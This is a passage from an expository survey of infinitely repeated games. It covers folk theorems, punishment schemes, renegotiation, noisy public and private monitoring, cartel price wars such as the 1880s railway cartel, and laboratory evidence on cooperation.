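In the example, one period in which both players harm is enough punishment. A player who goes along with it gets −1 and then averages 0.1 again, which is worth −(1−δ) + 0.1δ. A player who helps instead gets 0 for that period but then faces the whole punishment. Going along is therefore at least as good if its value is not negative, which requires δ ≥ 10/11, or about 0.91. The same condition deters deviations from the agreed pattern. The escalating threats fail even at δ = 0.9999, but here the players need no further threats because refusing to punish restarts a punishment that hurts both.

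In general, the punishment must be long enough that a deviator loses more from it than the largest possible one-period gain. It must also be short enough that enduring it and then returning to the agreed payoffs is better than getting the minmax payoff forever. When δ is near 1, each extra period of punishment lowers a player's average payoff only slightly, so some length always satisfies both requirements.

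### Three or more players

This method may fail with three players, because there may be no set of actions that minmaxes all of them at once. Fudenberg and Maskin give a game in which the folk theorem itself fails. Three players each choose heads or tails, and each gets 1 if all three choices match and 0 otherwise. Each player's minmax payoff is 0, because one opponent can choose heads and the other tails. Yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives a player less than 1/4, however patient the players are.

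The proof starts with a single period, in which each player chooses heads with some probability. Two of the three probabilities must be both at least 1/2 or both at most 1/2. The third player can choose heads in the first case and tails in the second, and so get at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Now let a be the lowest equilibrium payoff. In the first period of the worst equilibrium, some player can get at least 1/4, and whatever equilibrium follows gives at least a. So a ≥ (1−δ)/4 + δa, which means a ≥ 1/4. Since their payoffs are always identical, the players cannot hurt a deviator without hurting themselves just as much, or reward a punisher without rewarding the deviator.

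Their theorem for three or more players therefore requires that players' payoffs can be varied separately. This condition, called full dimensionality, holds when the set of feasible, individually rational payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players. With three players, the set must be a solid, not a flat surface or a line.

1. Players follow the agreed pattern.
2. If player j deviates, the others hold j to the minmax payoff for long enough to wipe out the gain.
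3. After that, they move permanently to a new pattern. It pays everyone somewhat less than the original one, but includes a small bonus for every player except j.

If anyone deviates in step 2 or 3, the players start step 2 again with that person as the target. A player who resists their own punishment gets at most 0 in that period and prolongs the punishment. A punisher who refuses to punish avoids the loss from punishing, but becomes the next target and loses the bonus forever. Suppose punishing lowers a player's payoff by 2 per period for ten periods, and the bonus is 0.05 per period. At δ = 0.999, the bonus is worth about 50 in total, while the loss from punishing is at most 20. As δ approaches 1, the total value of the bonus grows without limit, but the loss never exceeds 20.

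Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, proved the folk theorem under a weaker condition than full dimensionality. They required only that no two players have equivalent payoffs, meaning payoffs that become identical after a change of scale and starting point. This is enough because a threat only has to distinguish between two players at a time, the original deviator and a punisher who refuses to punish. For example, three players who divide a fixed sum violate full dimensionality, since two shares determine the third, but no two of them have equivalent payoffs. The weaker condition is also necessary in games where opponents cannot hold two players down to their lowest attainable payoffs at the same time.

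For games that violate even this condition, Abreu and colleagues report Wen's result that the folk theorem still holds if a higher floor replaces the minmax payoff. This floor is the lowest payoff that opponents can impose on a player when any one of the players with equivalent payoffs may make the best reply. In the matching game above, it is 1/4.

### One punishment per player

*On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) shows that players don't need a different response to every possible deviation. With n players, n+1 paths of play are enough, one to follow at the start and one punishment for each player. Whenever player i deviates, from the original path or from any punishment, player i's punishment begins from its first period. Abreu called the set of punishments a simple penal code. Every outcome of a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which nobody randomises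 is also the outcome of a subgame-perfect equilibrium with this structure.

With discounting, each player has a worst equilibrium, and no credible threat against that player is harsher. Players can therefore respond to every deviation, large or small, with the deviator's worst equilibrium. The punished player may be tempted in the short run to resist, but the threat of restarting the punishment is enough to prevent this.

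The two firms in the quantity game can use such a punishment to share the monopoly profit, with each producing 1/2 and earning 1/2. A firm that deviates can raise its profit to 9/16 for one period. If the punishment is a permanent return to the one-shot equilibrium, the agreement holds for δ of at least 9/17, about 0.53. Suppose instead that after any deviation both firms produce 5/6 for one period, which cuts the price to 1/3, and then return to the agreement. If either refuses to overproduce, they repeat the punishment. The agreement then holds for δ down to 9/32, about 0.28. The price war is much harsher than the one-shot equilibrium but brief, and firms accept it because cooperation follows.

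Fudenberg and Maskin (1990), in *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games*, examined when requiring threats to be credible reduces the set of payoffs that players can reach. Suppose that for each player some subgame-perfect equilibrium gives that player their minmax payoff. Then players can use credible threats to reach any payoffs they could reach with threats that aren't credible, at the same δ. The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest case, because permanent defection gives each player 0, their minmax payoff. The condition also holds in games where players can minmax an opponent without randomising and still earn more than their own minmax payoff while doing so.

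### Punishers who have to randomise

Some punishments work only if the punisher is unpredictable, as in matching pennies. But the other players see only the punisher's action, not the coin toss behind it. Suppose a punisher should choose between two actions with equal probability, and one gives the punisher a payoff 1 lower than the other. The punisher could always take the action with the higher payoff and claim to have chosen it at random.

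Fudenberg and Maskin's 1986 remedy is to adjust the punisher's later payoff according to the action taken. At δ = 0.99, a punisher who took the action with the higher immediate payoff then gets about 0.0101 less per period for the rest of the game. This loss has a present value of 1, which exactly offsets the immediate gain, so the punisher is willing to randomise as the strategy requires. The adjustment shrinks as δ approaches 1, and players can subtract it from the bonus that punishers receive anyway. If the punisher takes an action to which the strategy gives zero probability, everyone sees the deviation and punishes it directly.

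### A long-run player facing short-lived opponents

This remedy barely lowers payoffs when all the players are patient, because they randomise only in punishments that never happen in equilibrium. It can lower them a lot when one player stays in the game and meets a new opponent each period, as a manufacturer does with one-time customers. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990, *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*) assume that each new opponent knows the history but cares only about the current period, and so always makes a one-period best reply.

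Short-lived players always defect in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, which rules out cooperation. Having the short-lived player move first can restore it. The long-run player can then punish cheating immediately, and otherwise cooperates to keep the trust of later opponents.

In other games, the long-run player does best by being unpredictable. In this example, the long-run player chooses the row.

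| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 | −1, −100 |
| **Down** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |

If the long-run player plays Up and Down with equal probability, Left is a best reply for the opponent, and the long-run player averages 3. A patient long-run player can earn this average in equilibrium when opponents can check afterwards what probabilities the long-run player used, but when they see only the action, the long-run player can't earn more than 2 at any discount factor δ below 1.

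To see why, let v be the best equilibrium payoff and suppose it is above 2. The opponent must then play Left at the start with positive probability, which happens only if the long-run player is willing to play Down. But playing Down gives at most 2 now and at most v later, so v ≤ 2(1−δ) + δv. This implies v ≤ 2, a contradiction. (The full argument also covers the case where no equilibrium reaches v exactly.) For the long-run player to be indifferent between Up and Down, playing Up must lead to a later loss that offsets its immediate gain.

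The payoff of 2 is attainable. At δ = 0.9, the players can randomise as above and keep doing so after Down. After Up, they switch forever with probability 1/9 to the one-shot equilibrium of Down and Right, which gives the long-run player 0. Up and Down are then both worth 2 to the long-run player. The switch happens after 18 periods on average, even though nobody has deviated.

Fudenberg and colleagues show that a payoff of 3 becomes possible again if the long-run player does not discount and cares only about the long-run average. Adjustments over any finite stretch then do not lower that average, and luck averages out over time. This is one of the cases in which results for players who do not discount are a poor guide to results for very patient players who do.

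### Would the players forgive each other?

A subgame-perfect punishment is in each player's interest once the other is carrying it out, but it may still be bad for both. After one defection under grim trigger, both players get 0 forever. They would gain by agreeing to overlook the defection and cooperate again, and if they expect to do that, the threat does not deter defection.

Farrell and Maskin turned this objection into a requirement. They call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if no history leads to continuation payoffs that are worse for both players than those after some other history. Grim trigger fails this requirement because each player gets 0 after a deviation but 1 if both keep cooperating.

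A different punishment can also sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The defector does penance by cooperating for one period while the other player defects, and then both return to cooperation. If the defector refuses, the penance starts again. At δ = 0.6, the penance and the return to cooperation together give the defector a payoff of 0.2 and the victim 1.2. The victim would get only 1 by forgiving the defector immediately, and so has no reason to do so.

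The defector accepts the penance if −(1−δ) + δ ≥ 0, so δ must be at least 1/2, compared with 1/3 for grim trigger. Farrell and Maskin's payoffs amount to g = l = 0.5 on the scale used here. With these payoffs, the penance is less painful and works for any δ of at least 1/3, so the possibility of renegotiation does not raise the δ required. In *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) credit this result to van Damme.

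Renegotiation rules out more outcomes in other games. By the ordinary folk theorem, patient firms that compete on quantity can split the monopoly profit in almost any proportions. If their equilibrium must also be weakly renegotiation-proof, each firm must get more than one ninth of that profit. When firms compete on price, the minimum share is almost a third.

In stone-scissors-paper with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss or a tie, players could take turns winning and average 1/2 each. The only weakly renegotiation-proof payoffs are 1/3 each, as in the one-shot equilibrium. The punished player can always win at least as often as the punisher by playing a best reply, so nobody can punish without sharing the loss. Games like this are rare. *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) shows that almost every two-player game has an efficient weakly renegotiation-proof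 equilibrium when players are patient.

Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a mistake in the proof of Farrell and Maskin's sufficient conditions and repaired it by making the conditions slightly stronger. The result for price competition also relies on punishments in which a firm randomises its price and its rival can see the probabilities it uses. Farrell and Maskin thought this assumption harmless, but Safronov and Strulovici (2014), in *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, report counterexamples. If firms see only the actual price, each price has to lead to a different future, and some of those futures may be better for both firms than others.

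Safronov and Strulovici also question the requirement itself. In their model, one player may get the chance after each period to propose a new plan, which the other accepts or refuses. Suppose a punishment in the running example gives each player 0.3, and player 1 proposes a return to full cooperation. If both understand that refusing the offer gives the refuser 1.2 and the proposer 0.2, player 2 refuses, so player 1 does better not to propose it. A punishment that hurts both players can survive because they treat a proposal to end it as another deviation.

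For patient players with frequent chances to make proposals, they find that a payoff survives if each player gets more than both their minmax payoff and what they would get at the other player's favourite outcome. In the running example, a player gets −1 at the other's favourite outcome, so this condition excludes nothing that the folk theorem allows. In stone-scissors-paper, it permits 1/2 each. It does exclude payoffs when the players' interests largely coincide, because they have little to reward a refusal with. If both have the same favourite outcome, only that outcome survives.

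Renegotiation is therefore a serious objection to grim trigger as a description of how people behave, but only a weak objection to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, which can be sustained under both approaches. In larger groups, some players may strike a deal without the rest, which is why Farrell and Maskin doubted that their concepts suited more than two players. Ali, Miller and Yang (2017), in *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement*, studied games in which many partners punish a player who cheats one of them. They found that renegotiation does not weaken the threat at all if everyone sees what happened. Ali and Liu (2026) study the more general problem of groups that act jointly.

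### A theory that permits nearly everything

If patient players can enforce almost any outcome, the theory predicts little about which one they will choose. In a 1993 paper that Dal Bó and Fréchette quote, Fudenberg and Maskin themselves called the theory "somewhat disappointing" because its predictions are not sharp.

The difficulty applies to behaviour as well as average payoffs. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, showed that subgame perfection puts virtually no restriction on what an observer might see over a finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game. In the running example at δ = 0.99, any record of play lasting up to 68 periods is consistent with equilibrium. One player may even cooperate in all 68 periods while the other defects. The exploited player accepts this if both will cooperate forever afterwards and any departure would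 bring permanent defection. At the start, this is worth 2 × 0.99^68 − 1, or about 0.01, to the exploited player, which is better than the 0 from permanent defection.

A small chance that an opponent is irrational can explain cooperation in long games with a known end, but it does not by itself narrow the set of possible outcomes. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) showed that in two-player games they could support approximately any feasible, individually rational payoffs by varying the rule an irrational opponent might follow, however small the chance of meeting one. They suggested that one could still argue for or against an equilibrium based on how plausible the necessary kind of irrationality is.

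When players are not patient enough, many outcomes cannot be enforced, and a small change in payoffs can determine which ones remain possible. Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, describe a prisoner's dilemma that pays 2 each for cooperation, 0 each for defection and −3 to a lone cooperator. The game never ends, but the discount factor starts close to 1 and falls gradually towards 1/2. If a lone defector earns 5, defecting on a cooperator gains 3, while future cooperation is eventually worth only about 2. Cooperation therefore fails late in the game, and players who expect this also defect earlier, all the way back to the start, so permanent defection is the only equilibrium outcome. If a lone defector earns 4, the gain is only 2, and when the discount factor falls slowly enough, players can sustain any feasible, individually rational payoffs.

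When many equilibria remain, researchers need another way to choose among them. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) acknowledge that they sometimes implicitly assume players coordinate on a cooperative equilibrium when one exists. Dal Bó and Fréchette regard experiments as a better way to choose. The laboratory results described earlier suggest that the mere existence of a cooperative equilibrium is a poor reason to expect cooperation.

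## Noisy evidence that all players share

Players never carry out most of the punishments described so far, because nobody deviates and everyone can see this. If the evidence can be wrong, players sometimes have to punish although nobody deviated, and this lowers their payoffs even in the best equilibrium.

Suppose that after each period of the running example both players see the same signal, either good or bad. It is bad with probability f = 0.1 if both cooperated, and with probability q = 0.5 if one of them defected. As before, players learn their payoffs only at the end, so the signal is their only evidence about each other's actions.

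### What false alarms cost

Grim trigger does badly here. If both players defect forever after the first bad signal, cooperation lasts ten periods on average, however patient they are. Their average payoff is (1−δ)/(1−δ+δf), which falls from 0.53 at δ = 0.9 to 0.09 at δ = 0.99 because more patient players give more weight to the periods after cooperation ends.

A milder punishment does better. After a bad signal, let a public random draw decide whether both players defect forever or carry on as if nothing had happened. Call the average payoff from this arrangement v, and let K be the average amount by which a bad signal lowers the value of play from the next period on. A defector gains g in the current period, which has weight 1−δ, and raises the chance of a bad signal from f to q. Players therefore cooperate if

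(1−δ)g ≤ δ(q−f)K.

Cooperating players also lose K whenever the signal is bad by chance, so they want K to be as small as this condition allows, which is (1−δ)g/(δ(q−f)). Their payoff is then v = (1−δ) + δ(v − fK), and substituting for K gives

v = 1 − gf/(q−f).

With g = 0.5, f = 0.1 and q = 0.5, v is 0.875. This is the best that players can do if they are always punished together and do not randomise between cooperating and defecting.

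| δ | Chance that a bad signal ends cooperation | Average periods until cooperation ends | Average payoff | Payoff if every bad signal ends cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.99 | 10 | 0.875 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 63 | 0.875 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 693 | 0.875 | 0.09 |

K cannot be larger than v, because the worst punishment is permanent defection, which is worth 0. This limit requires δ to be at least 1/1.7, or about 0.59. Beyond that point, more patience does not help. A smaller K is enough to deter a more patient player, but that player also gives more weight to later false alarms, and the two effects cancel exactly.

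If f = 0, the formula gives v = 1 and the condition on δ becomes the one derived earlier for detection without false alarms. For any other f, the loss is g/(q/f − 1), so for a given g it depends only on how many times more likely a bad signal is after a defection than after cooperation. A signal with f = 0.01 and q = 0.05 lowers the players' payoff by the same 0.125, although it misses 95% of defections. The players must be more patient, however, with δ at least 0.935.

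### Price wars in which nobody cheats

Edward Green and Robert Porter used this idea to explain why cartels have price wars in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). As in the case described earlier, firms choose how much to produce but see only a market price that also depends on random demand. They restrict output until the price falls below an agreed trigger price. They then produce the higher quantities of the one-shot equilibrium for a fixed number of periods, regardless of the price, before restricting output again.

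A firm that produces a little more than its share earns more now, but makes it more likely that the price will fall below the trigger. In equilibrium the marginal gain equals the marginal expected loss, and no firm cheats. Every firm can work out that the others haven't cheated, so when the price falls below the trigger, they all know that demand was weak.

They start the price war anyway. As with Friedman's punishment, no firm gains by holding back alone. If they all agreed to ignore low prices, extra production would carry no risk and the restricted output would no longer be an equilibrium. (This is open to the renegotiation objection from the previous section, since all the firms would like to skip the war once it is due.)

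The running example has the same structure. At δ = 0.9, players who respond to each bad signal by defecting for two periods and then cooperating again average 0.854, only slightly less than 0.875, and they don't need a random draw. Firms have one more option because they can choose any quantity. In the most profitable arrangement, they generally produce somewhat more than the monopoly output in normal times. This reduces their profit only a little and weakens the temptation to cheat, so price wars can be shorter or rarer.

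Economists had usually interpreted a sudden fall in prices followed by a sudden recovery as a cartel breaking down and re-forming. Some argued that governments did not need to intervene in such an industry, since competition was already breaking up the cartel. In Green and Porter's model, however, these price wars keep the collusion stable.

### The railway cartel of the 1880s

Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, looked for this pattern in 328 weeks of data, from 1880 to 1886, on the Joint Executive Committee, a legal cartel of American railroads that carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast. In a lecture at MIT, Ellison says that the cartel's manager, Albert Fink, paid people to count the grain cars leaving Chicago. The railroads therefore knew each other's quantities but not the secret discounts that rivals might be giving. Green and Porter assume the reverse, but the problem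 is the same, because a railroad with a large share of the traffic might have cut its price or just been lucky.

Porter estimated demand and pricing together and tested whether the railroads switched between two kinds of pricing. Shipping on the Great Lakes helped him separate demand from pricing. When the lakes were free of ice, ships took some of the grain, which shifted demand for rail without otherwise affecting how the railroads priced. Porter rejected the hypothesis that there had been no switches. The average rate was about 28 cents per hundred pounds in the weeks classed as cooperative and 16 cents in the others. At the start of the first price war, the rate fell from 35 cents to 16 in a single week.

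*Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013) reports that Porter estimated the cartel was cooperating in 246 of the 328 weeks. Contemporary press reports implied only 203. Green and Porter describe a hypothetical industry with parameters close to Porter's estimates, in which a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks.

Two levels of pricing are consistent with Green and Porter's theory, but the theory also requires that price wars follow suspicious market outcomes and that the risk of a price war is large enough to deter cheating. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, re-examined the same cartel and found some support for the theory. When the cartel was cooperating, it had about a 97% chance of cooperating again the next week. During a price war, it had about a 7% chance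 of returning to cooperation the next week, which implies that wars lasted about 14 weeks on average. Wars were more likely to start after one railroad had an unusually large share of the traffic or after demand was unexpectedly high, but these effects were only marginally significant.

The estimated triggers were too weak to deter cheating. A railroad that gained 10% of the market by secretly cutting its price would have raised the chance of a price war by only a few percentage points, so cheating would have been profitable. Ellison suggests that Fink may have been too slow to declare price wars. In that case the railroads probably did cheat, and there is some evidence of weeks with suspiciously high demand. Alternatively, Fink may have used a better measure of suspicion than the ones that survive in the data. There were only between 8 and 11 price wars, too few to tell which explanation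 is right.

Mariuzzo and Walsh added grain prices from Chicago and New York and found that price wars followed unexpected movements in the New York grain price, while unusual market shares did not explain them. This is closer to Green and Porter's account, in which a shock that no firm caused starts the war. Levenstein, in *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?*, used a bromine cartel's own records from 1885 to 1914 to study how it worked. The members' patience, information and ability to design punishments all affected whether they managed to collude, as repeated-game models predict.

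### Moving payoffs instead of destroying them

A bad signal in the running example lowers both players' future payoffs because it does not reveal who, if anyone, defected. In a well-known example that Radner, Myerson and Maskin published in 1986, two partners each decide whether to work hard on a joint project and see only whether it succeeds. However patient they are, their equilibrium payoffs stay a fixed distance below what full effort would give them.

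Now suppose instead that the players see a separate signal about each of them. Player 1's signal is bad with probability 0.1 if player 1 cooperates and 0.5 if player 1 defects, and player 2's signal works the same way. When player 1's signal is bad, the players can lower player 1's future payoff by K and raise player 2's by K, for example by letting player 2 defect more often in later periods while player 1 cooperates. Player 1 still has the same reason not to defect. Player 2's actions do not affect the chance of receiving K, so this reward does not change player 2's incentives. While both cooperate, each player gains as much on average from the other's false alarms as they lose from their own, so false alarms do not lower their average payoffs.

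Such swaps are not always feasible. At δ = 0.99, K is about 0.0126, but starting from payoffs of exactly 1 each, player 2 can gain at most about 0.003 when player 1 gives up that much. The players therefore have to aim for slightly less than 1 each, which makes the swaps feasible. K shrinks in proportion to 1−δ, so the more patient the players are, the closer to 1 they can aim.

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin turned this into a general result in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (1994). Sufficiently patient players can get as close as they like to any payoffs that everyone prefers to a one-shot equilibrium and, under further conditions, to any feasible, individually rational payoffs. The two most important requirements are that a player's deviation changes the probabilities of the signals, and that it changes them differently from anyone else's deviation. For example, people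 cannot tell from a restaurant's total tips whether the cook or the waiter was careless, but they can tell from separate complaints about the food and the service. Signals that meet these requirements can be very noisy.

When two players each have two actions, telling their deviations apart requires at least three possible signals. The 1986 partnership example has only two, success and failure, and the running example also has only two.

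Even with good signals, the result holds only in the limit as δ approaches 1 with the signals held fixed, so it does not show how patient players must be when the signals are poor.

### A bound that combines patience and precision

Sugaya and Wolitzky give a direct answer to that question. For any equilibrium and any deviation by any player,

deviation gain ≤ √[(δ/(1−δ)) × detectability × payoff variance].

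All three quantities are averages over the whole game, with earlier periods weighted more heavily in the usual way. The payoff variance measures how much the player's one-period payoff varies in the course of play. To calculate detectability, take the difference between each signal's probability with and without the deviation, square it, divide by the signal's probability without the deviation, and add up the results. For the signal in the running example it is

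0.4²/0.1 + 0.4²/0.9 = 1.6 + 0.18 ≈ 1.78.

Almost all of this comes from the bad signal, which is rare when both players cooperate.

The argument for the bound starts from the fact that players are deterred only if their future payoffs depend on the signal. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a deviator's expected loss in future payoffs is at most √(detectability × variance of future payoffs). Future payoffs are made up of later one-period payoffs, so they can vary only if those do. Summed over all periods, the variation in future payoffs therefore cannot exceed the variation in the one-period payoffs that players actually receive.

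If both players cooperated in every period, the payoff variance would be zero and the bound would allow no deviation gain. Permanent cooperation is therefore impossible with a noisy signal of this kind, at any δ below 1. In the equilibrium with v = 0.875, the players cooperate for 87.5% of the discounted time and defect for the rest. The average deviation gain is 0.44, the detectability is 1.56 and the payoff variance is 0.109. With these values, the bound requires δ to be at least 0.53, which is close to the equilibrium's true threshold of 0.59.

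Patience and precision are substitutes because the bound depends only on the product of δ/(1−δ) and detectability. If detectability falls to a quarter of its old value, quadrupling δ/(1−δ) leaves the bound unchanged. Sugaya and Wolitzky work through a prisoner's dilemma with g = l = 1 in which the players see a separate signal about each player's action, correct with probability π. If π is 0.6 and δ is 0.9, each player's average payoff is at most 0.87. If π falls to 0.55, the bound at the same δ is 0.5, and δ must rise to about 0.974 to restore 0.87.

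The square root makes the bound much stricter than earlier ones, which grew in proportion to 1/(1−δ). At δ = 0.99, δ/(1−δ) is 99 and its square root is about 10. Earlier work bounded the strength of incentives after a single history, while Sugaya and Wolitzky bound their average strength across histories. Players can make incentives very strong at one moment by letting later play depend mostly on what happens then, but this weakens them at other moments.

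Their matching positive result, described earlier, also requires that no signal be too rare compared with 1−δ. A very rare signal can be very informative when it appears, but players would have to attach an enormous punishment or reward to it, which the game may not offer.

In *Repeated games with many players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky extend this approach to large groups. They assume that random errors affect each player independently, and measure the signals by their channel capacity, the most information they can carry about actions in one period. If this capacity divided by the number of players is much smaller than the discount rate, cooperation is impossible. For example, a pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, which in a group of 10,000 is 0.0001 bits per player, far less than a discount rate of 0.01. A folk theorem gives a near converse when the signals identify deviations well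 enough. If the players' payoffs must all rise and fall together, as when the whole group is rewarded or punished at once, cooperation requires much more patience or much better information.

### Finer signals and later ones

Suppose the bad signal in the running example can be mildly bad or very bad. When both players cooperate, these have probabilities 0.09 and 0.01. When one defects, they have probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. The total probability of a bad signal is still 0.1 after cooperation and 0.5 after a defection. A defection makes a very bad signal 20 times as likely, but makes a bad signal of either kind only 5 times as likely. If players punish only after very bad signals, their payoff is 1 − 0.5 × 0.01/0.19, or about 0.974. They need a δ of about 0.73 instead of 0.59, because they miss more defections and so have to punish harder.

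Kandori (1992), in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, showed that when players base their play on public signals, a more precise signal of current actions never shrinks the set of payoffs they can reach. This is because they can use a public random draw to blur any detail they do not want.

Learning sooner is a different matter, as Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce showed in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (1991). Suppose that the players of the running example receive their signals in batches, once every T periods, and risk punishment only if all T signals in the batch are bad. A player who defects once in a batch makes this 5 times likelier, the same ratio as before. But the players now pay for a false alarm only once per batch, and the same expected cost deters a defection in any of its T periods. The average payoff is

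v = 1 − [gf/(q−f)] × (1−δ)/(1−δ^T),

and the last factor approaches 1/T as δ approaches 1. Defecting several times in one batch is even less attractive, because each defection multiplies the chance of punishment by five.

| Periods per batch, T | Average payoff when δ is close to 1 | Lowest δ at which the scheme works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.938 | 0.935 |
| 3 | 0.958 | 0.993 |
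| 5 | 0.975 | 0.99992 |

This works only if the players don't see the signals until the end of the batch. A player who learned after the first period that the signal was good would know that the batch could no longer trigger a punishment, and could defect freely in the remaining periods. More precise information about what players have just done helps them, but getting it early can hurt them by revealing when it is safe to cheat. The patience required also rises rapidly with the size of the batch, because a run of bad signals becomes so rare that the punishment for it has to be extremely severe.

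### Testing before punishing

In *Test-then-Punish*, Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) study players who agree to choose their actions at random with certain probabilities. The players see each other's actions but not the probabilities behind them. They keep testing whether the observed actions fit the agreement, and switch permanently to punishment once the evidence against someone is strong enough. The paper compares this with auditors who look for accounts that depart from expected trends, and with anti-doping authorities that track an athlete's blood values over time.

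One version uses a test that remains valid however long it runs. In the running example, the players could keep a score that starts at 1 and multiply it by 5 after each bad signal and by 5/9 after each good one. Each factor is the signal's probability when one player defects divided by its probability when both cooperate. While both players cooperate, the expected score stays at 1, and Ville's inequality implies that the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If one player defects in every period, the score reaches 20 after about seven periods on average.

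Players who punish forever once the score reaches 20 would average at least 0.95 if they always cooperated, which is above the 0.875 limit. They can exceed the limit only because the rule is not an equilibrium of the running example. After a run of good signals, the score is close to zero, and a player could then defect several times with almost no risk. Capitaine and colleagues acknowledge that their version of the test has this kind of limitation. It deters only players who deviate in the same way in every period, and it gives a Nash equilibrium in that restricted sense.

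Their second version divides the game into blocks, runs a new test on each block, and punishes forever if any block fails. It deters arbitrary deviations and is subgame perfect, but it no longer limits the chance of a false punishment over the whole game. For both versions, they show that sufficiently patient players can get close to any feasible, individually rational payoffs. They also relax the usual definitions of equilibrium so that players may ignore very unlikely histories.

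### What people do when signals are noisy

Laboratory subjects seem to understand that a single bad outcome is weak evidence. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which each game continued with probability 7/8 and the computer sometimes reversed a player's move, with probability 1/8 in the main treatments. Players saw the move their partner ended up making, but not whether the partner had intended it. They therefore knew whose move had been bad, and the signals meet the conditions of Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin's theorem.

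A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the treatment. With the lowest benefit, always defecting is the only equilibrium, and subjects cooperated 32% of the time. In the other three treatments, where cooperation can be an equilibrium, they cooperated 49% to 61% of the time. With the highest benefit, subjects cooperated 78% of the time without errors, 82% when errors had probability 1/16, and 59% when they had probability 1/8.

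Subjects adapted to the noise mainly by waiting longer before they punished.

| Behaviour in treatments where cooperation can be an equilibrium | With errors | Without errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated right after the partner's first defection | 63–77% | 13–42% |
| Returned to cooperation after it had broken down | 18–33% | 6–28% |
| Used strategies that look back more than one round | 65% | 28% |

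A cooperative partner's move appears as a defection one time in eight, but as two defections in a row only one time in 64. One of the most common cooperative strategies punished only after two consecutive defections. Others were lenient versions of grim trigger, which wait for two or three defections before defecting permanently. Tit-for-tat was rare, although it was common in Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment without noise. In the treatments with cooperative equilibria, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones, and the successful ones were lenient about a first defection.

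Play did not settle into a single equilibrium. No strategy accounted for more than 30% of subjects in any treatment, and in every treatment a substantial number always defected, even where this paid poorly. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that subjects had not finished learning, since the best reply to such a mix of strategies is hard to find. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, the study's entry in FORRT's online replication atlas, records a successful replication in 2016.

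In a related experiment, Rand and Fudenberg, with Anna Dreber, kept the random errors but let subjects see what their partners had intended. Cooperation returned to about the level of games without noise. Most subjects responded only to intentions and used simpler strategies with shorter memories. The errors still changed the payoffs, so most of the drop in cooperation in the original experiment must have come from uncertainty about partners' intentions.

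Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, compared three kinds of information in the same prisoner's dilemma. Some subjects saw past actions perfectly, some saw a noisy public signal, and some saw separate noisy signals that their partner could not see. Subjects sustained cooperation in all three treatments. With either kind of noisy signal, they used more complex and more lenient strategies than with perfect information, which reduced the efficiency lost to noise.

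## Evidence that each player sees alone

Players who see the same signal can start a punishment together, but when signals are private, one player may have to start it alone, which may end cooperation that was working.

Suppose each player in the running example now gets a private signal, good or bad, about the other's action. Each signal is wrong with probability 0.01, and the two signals' errors are independent. As before, players learn their payoffs only at the end.

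### Why nobody starts the punishment

Suppose both players use grim trigger, and player 1 gets a bad signal in the first period. Grim trigger begins with cooperation, so player 1 knows the signal is an error. Player 2 has probably received a good signal and will cooperate again with probability 0.99. At δ = 0.9, player 1 gains by defecting only if he believes the chance that player 2 is still cooperating is below about 0.13. Player 1 therefore ignores the bad signal. But player 2 can work this out in advance and defect in the first period without risk of punishment, so cooperation never starts.

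Hitoshi Matsushima turned this argument into a theorem in 1991. With independent signals, players who do not randomise must in general play a one-shot equilibrium in every period. As long as nobody's play has depended on a signal, a player's own signals contain no information about what the opponent has seen or will do. The player then has the same best reply after every signal, so the next period's play does not depend on signals either. The exception is when a player has several equally good replies, and most of the remedies rely on this.

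Correlated errors also help sustain cooperation. In *Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Private Monitoring*, Bhaskar and Obara (2000) calculate that if half of each player's errors coincide with an error by the other, a player who gets a bad first signal believes there is only a 0.5 chance that the opponent is still cooperating. Grim trigger is then an equilibrium for δ between roughly 0.34 and 0.6. A public signal is the extreme case, in which the players' errors always coincide.

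### Some doubt at the start

Tadashi Sekiguchi found the first way around the problem for independent signals in 1997, and explains it in *On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (2000). Before play begins, each player privately chooses grim trigger with high probability and permanent defection otherwise. A bad signal in the first period may then mean that the other player really did defect.

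Take δ = 0.36, just above the threshold of 1/3. Each player is indifferent between the two strategies if the other chooses grim trigger with probability 0.96, so both randomise, choosing grim trigger with that probability. From then on, a player wants to cooperate when the chance that the opponent is still cooperating is above 0.96, and to defect when it is below.

- After a good signal in the first period, the chance rises from 0.96 to 0.99, and the player cooperates.
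- After a bad signal in the first period, it falls to 0.19, and the player defects.
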